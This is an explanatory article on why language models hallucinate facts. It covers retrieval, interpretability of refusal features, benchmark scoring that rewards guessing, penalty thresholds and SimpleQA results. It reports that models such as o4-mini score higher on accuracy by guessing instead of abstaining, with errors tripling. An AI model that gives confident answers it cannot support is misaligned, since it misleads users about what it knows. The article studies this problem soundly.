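Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning can also help a model recall facts it has stored, but helps much less with facts it hasn't stored. OpenAI's o4-mini reasons before it answers, but it still got about three quarters of SimpleQA wrong. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as in which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. When the answer is neither in the question nor stored in the model, the model can look it up or abstain.

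### Looking the fact up

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches the web or a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. If the results include a person's birthday, the model only has to read it there, so it no longer matters how often the date appeared in training.

Retrieval helps most with the facts that models get wrong most often. *When Not to Trust Language Models*, which introduced the PopQA questions, found that models with retrieval did much better on obscure subjects than far larger models without it, though the larger models remained competitive on popular subjects. Using retrieval only for less popular subjects was more accurate and cost less than using it for every question.

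A search may return a page about someone else with the same name or a page with the wrong date. The model may also misread a correct page, and some birthdays are on no public page. Kalai and colleagues point out that when a search finds nothing, the model must still either guess or say it doesn't know, and that the usual scoring still rewards guessing.

Kalai and colleagues write on OpenAI's website that some models get nearly 100% on SimpleQA. Those models presumably had access to search, because Gemini 3 Pro got only 71% in a test described below. The researchers expect accuracy in ordinary use to stay below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or concern unavailable information.

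Developers could instead train the missing facts into the model. However, Kalai and colleagues cite Gekhman and others, who found that fine-tuning a model on new information can reduce hallucinations at first but increase them later.

### How a model recognises an unfamiliar name

A model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer to abstain at the right times. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such a sign in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's internal activity into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features strengthen or weaken one another.

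Researchers found that the model declines to answer by default. When a user asks a question, a group of "can't answer" features becomes active. A familiar name activates other features, associated with known answers, that suppress this group. The model therefore answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented person.

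The researchers then switched on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, and the model named a sport for him. This shows that the features affect whether the model answers, which a probe alone could not show.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Asked about Josh Batson, a less widely known researcher, it declined to name one. Suppressing the "known answer" features in the Karpathy question made the model apologise and say it couldn't name a paper with confidence.

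A model's familiarity with a name is an unreliable guide to whether it has stored arbitrary facts about that person. Hundreds of web pages may mention a scientist, but only one of them, or none, may give the scientist's birthday. The three dates DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday could be errors of this kind, although nobody has examined that model's features to check. Conversely, if a name seems unfamiliar, a model may decline to give a fact it has stored.

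The evidence comes from a handful of prompts on one fairly small model, and the researchers report that their method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even so, the evidence shows a model abstaining based on whether it recognises the subject, whereas a base model's abstention depends on how often writers abstain.

Recognizing that it can't answer a question can be easier for a model than answering correctly. On OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues give the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can simply decline a question in that language. A model that has learned some Māori has the harder task of estimating whether it has learned enough to answer.

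### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under this rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Someone who guesses 3,650 unknown birthdays at random will get about ten right, while someone who abstains will score zero.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine score answers only as correct or incorrect. The exception, WildBench, uses another language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get 5 or 6.

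The tenth test on their list, Humanity's Last Exam, also measures how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues argue that this doesn't measure hallucination either, because a model could answer every question wrong, state 0% confidence each time, and have no calibration error.

A model can score higher on accuracy while making more errors, as two OpenAI models show. The table gives their results on SimpleQA, first as OpenAI published them and then from a rerun for the Nature paper. For the last two rows, the researchers added an instruction to make a best guess when unsure.

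| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, published | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini, published | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, rerun | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In both the published results and the rerun, o4-mini is more accurate than the other model but makes about three to four times as many errors. When both models are told to guess, the other model is more accurate, so o4-mini's lead came from its willingness to guess, not from knowing more.

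The rerun also suggests that GPT-5-mini had some ability to predict which questions it would get wrong, and that it tended to abstain on those. Without the instruction to guess, about 43% of its answers were right. With the instruction, it answered many more questions, but only about 9% of the additional answers were right.

How much scoring contributes to hallucination in practice is less certain. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations don't cause hallucinations directly. They claim that developers choose training data, designs and finished models partly by evaluation scores, and so end up favouring models that guess. This is plausible, but they did not train otherwise identical models towards different scores to measure the effect.

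### How confident a model should be before answering

Penalties for wrong answers remove the incentive to guess. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. A model that is right with probability $p$ can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

if it answers. This is greater than zero exactly when $p(1-t) > (1-p)t$. Multiplying out gives $p - pt > t - pt$, which simplifies to

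$$p > t.$$

The model should therefore answer only when it is more than $t$ confident. This threshold is 50% when the penalty for an error is 1 point, 75% when it is 3 points, and 90% when it is 9 points. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2 points. If the model knows nothing about a person's birthday, a random guess scores worse on average than abstaining when the penalty is above 1/364 of a point.

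Exams have long used such penalties. The American SAT used to take off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five choices, which corresponds to a threshold of 20%. A blind guess therefore gained nothing on average, but a student who could rule out one choice did better by guessing.

Even a small penalty for errors reverses the ranking of the two OpenAI models. In the rerun without instructions, GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini once the penalty exceeds about 0.08 points per error. With a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 per 100 questions and o4-mini about −56, both worse than the zero a program would score by always abstaining.

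The same incentives arise if an error earns zero points and an abstention earns $t$ points. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their experiments because they found it easier to explain.

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, and the new proposal is to state the penalty in the question. When the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often does best if the penalty is high, and one that rarely abstains does best if it is low, but neither has the information to adjust. Stating the penalty lets a single model do best in both cases by changing how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration, which can be tested by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at different confidence thresholds.

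Behavioural calibration differs from the calibration in the theorems. A model that abstains on every unknown birthday is not calibrated in the theorems' sense, but it can still estimate accurately how likely its answers are to be right, which is all the threshold rule requires.

Having a model answer only when its confidence is above a threshold limits errors about rare facts but doesn't eliminate them. Even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated and the threshold is 90%, up to 10% of its answers will be wrong. Raising the threshold reduces these errors, but the model also withholds more correct answers.

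### Checking two answers against each other

The Nature paper tests whether stated scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucination. A model answers a question twice, independently, and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains.

Comparing two answers to the same question works well when a model spreads its guesses widely. Two random guesses at a birthday agree only once in 365 times, so the check catches nearly all of them. It works less well if the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. If a model names 3 July half the time for someone whose birthday it doesn't know, its two answers will agree at least a quarter of the time.

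The check also discards some correct answers. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $q$ each time, both answers are correct with probability $q^2$. A fact that the model recalls half the time therefore passes the check only a quarter of the time.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried the method on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four leading reasoning models. Each cell in the table shows the result for the model alone, then the result with the check. They report accuracy and a score that deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, so subtracting the score from accuracy gives the share of wrong answers.

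| | Right, scoring unstated | Wrong, scoring unstated | Right, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 71% → 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 50% → 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 46% → 47% |

When the question didn't state how answers would be scored, the check cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors by about two thirds but lowered its accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer who judged models by accuracy would reject the check. When the question stated that only correct answers count, accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.73. The other three models showed the same pattern.

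In the second case, errors carried no penalty, so abstaining was pointless, and the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The rise to 0.73 therefore shows the benefit of a second attempt, not of abstention. The comparison is still a fair test of incentives, because a model can switch procedures only if the scoring rule is available to it.

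The check also improves scores when a penalty applies but isn't stated. With the check, Gemini's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 under a hidden penalty of 1 point, and from 0.46 to 0.55 under a stated one. Stating the scoring rule lets a developer adopt the check without losing accuracy on tests that have no penalty.

Models usually abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. This suggests they were considerably overconfident in their answers.

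Kalai and colleagues caution that the experiment was not a controlled comparison of the models, which ran on default settings. They also concede that tests with unstated scoring are more realistic, because users rarely specify a confidence threshold or a penalty for wrong answers. The model therefore has to infer how much an error matters, which varies widely. They note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift.

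A model can also give a less precise answer, as a person would, instead of choosing between an exact one and "I don't know." If its confidence is fairly high for the season but not for the day, "sometime in autumn" is more useful than either, though a test that accepts only exact dates gives it no credit.

### Error rates in late 2026

Some widely followed tests now penalise errors. One is *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently. It covers subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Abstentions count as zero, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

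The company also reports a hallucination rate, defined as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right. A model that answered 90% of questions correctly and the rest wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%, even though only 10% of its answers were false.

On this measure, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, compared with 46 for Fable 5.1.

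These figures imply that Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and abstained or answered incompletely on about 10%. They also imply that Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59%, wrong on about 5%, and gave no full answer to the remaining 37% or so. Fable 5.1 gave more right answers, whether from knowledge or successful guessing, but about two thirds of its other responses were wrong. Carbon is therefore the better choice if the scoring deducts more than about half a point for a wrong answer.

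Gemini 4 Argon's low hallucination rate also involves a tradeoff, because the model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and abstained or gave incomplete answers on most of the others. This follows from its 4% hallucination rate and its net score, which can't exceed 46 because it isn't among the three highest.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than the older Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

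The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 12.2% to 4.2% in the company's own testing. The 4.2% rate can't be compared directly with Gemini 4 Argon's 4%, because a hallucination rate depends on the questions and the denominator. Artificial Analysis's results also don't show how often models err about facts that appear once in their training data, since the test does not select questions by how often their answers occur there.

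### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu and colleagues' claim that hallucination is inevitable rests on a proof about computable functions. They suppose that every question $s$ has one correct answer $f(s)$, and count any other output as a hallucination. Take a list of all the models under consideration, $h_1, h_2, h_3, \dots$, and a list of all possible questions, $s_1, s_2, s_3, \dots$. Now choose the correct answers so that

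$$f(s_j) \ne h_i(s_j) \quad \text{for every } i \le j.$$

We can always choose a correct answer to question $s_j$ that none of the first $j$ models gives, because there are infinitely many possible answers and only $j$ models have to be wrong. The first model is then wrong about every question, the second about every question from $s_2$ onwards, and so on, so every model on the list is wrong about infinitely many questions. More training doesn't prevent this, because the list can include each model at every stage of its training.

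Suzuki, He and colleagues object in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that the proof doesn't show how often anyone would ask those questions. Suppose question $s_j$ comes up with probability $1/2^j$. The twenty-first model on the list may be wrong about every question from $s_{21}$ onwards, but those questions together have a probability of only $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million.

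The general argument is that a finite set of questions always accounts for nearly everything people ask. With enough good training data, a model could learn the answers to all of these, making the probability of a hallucination as small as one likes. This answers the computability argument, but enough data is hard to get for rare facts. The training text would have to include nearly every birthday that anyone asks about, and many birthdays never appear in public text.

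Kalai and colleagues reject inevitability for a different reason. Their lower limit on errors applies only to calibrated base models, and a model can avoid it by abstaining. Under Xu and colleagues' definition, abstaining doesn't help, because "I don't know" differs from the correct answer and so counts as a hallucination. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether an abstention is an error. For someone who asks about a birthday, it usually isn't, because admitting ignorance doesn't mislead them.

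If a model is allowed to abstain, some questions will inevitably go unanswered. To answer as many as it safely can, it has to distinguish the facts it recalls reliably from those it doesn't. The SimpleQA results show that leading models in early 2026 still answered too often when their recall was unreliable.
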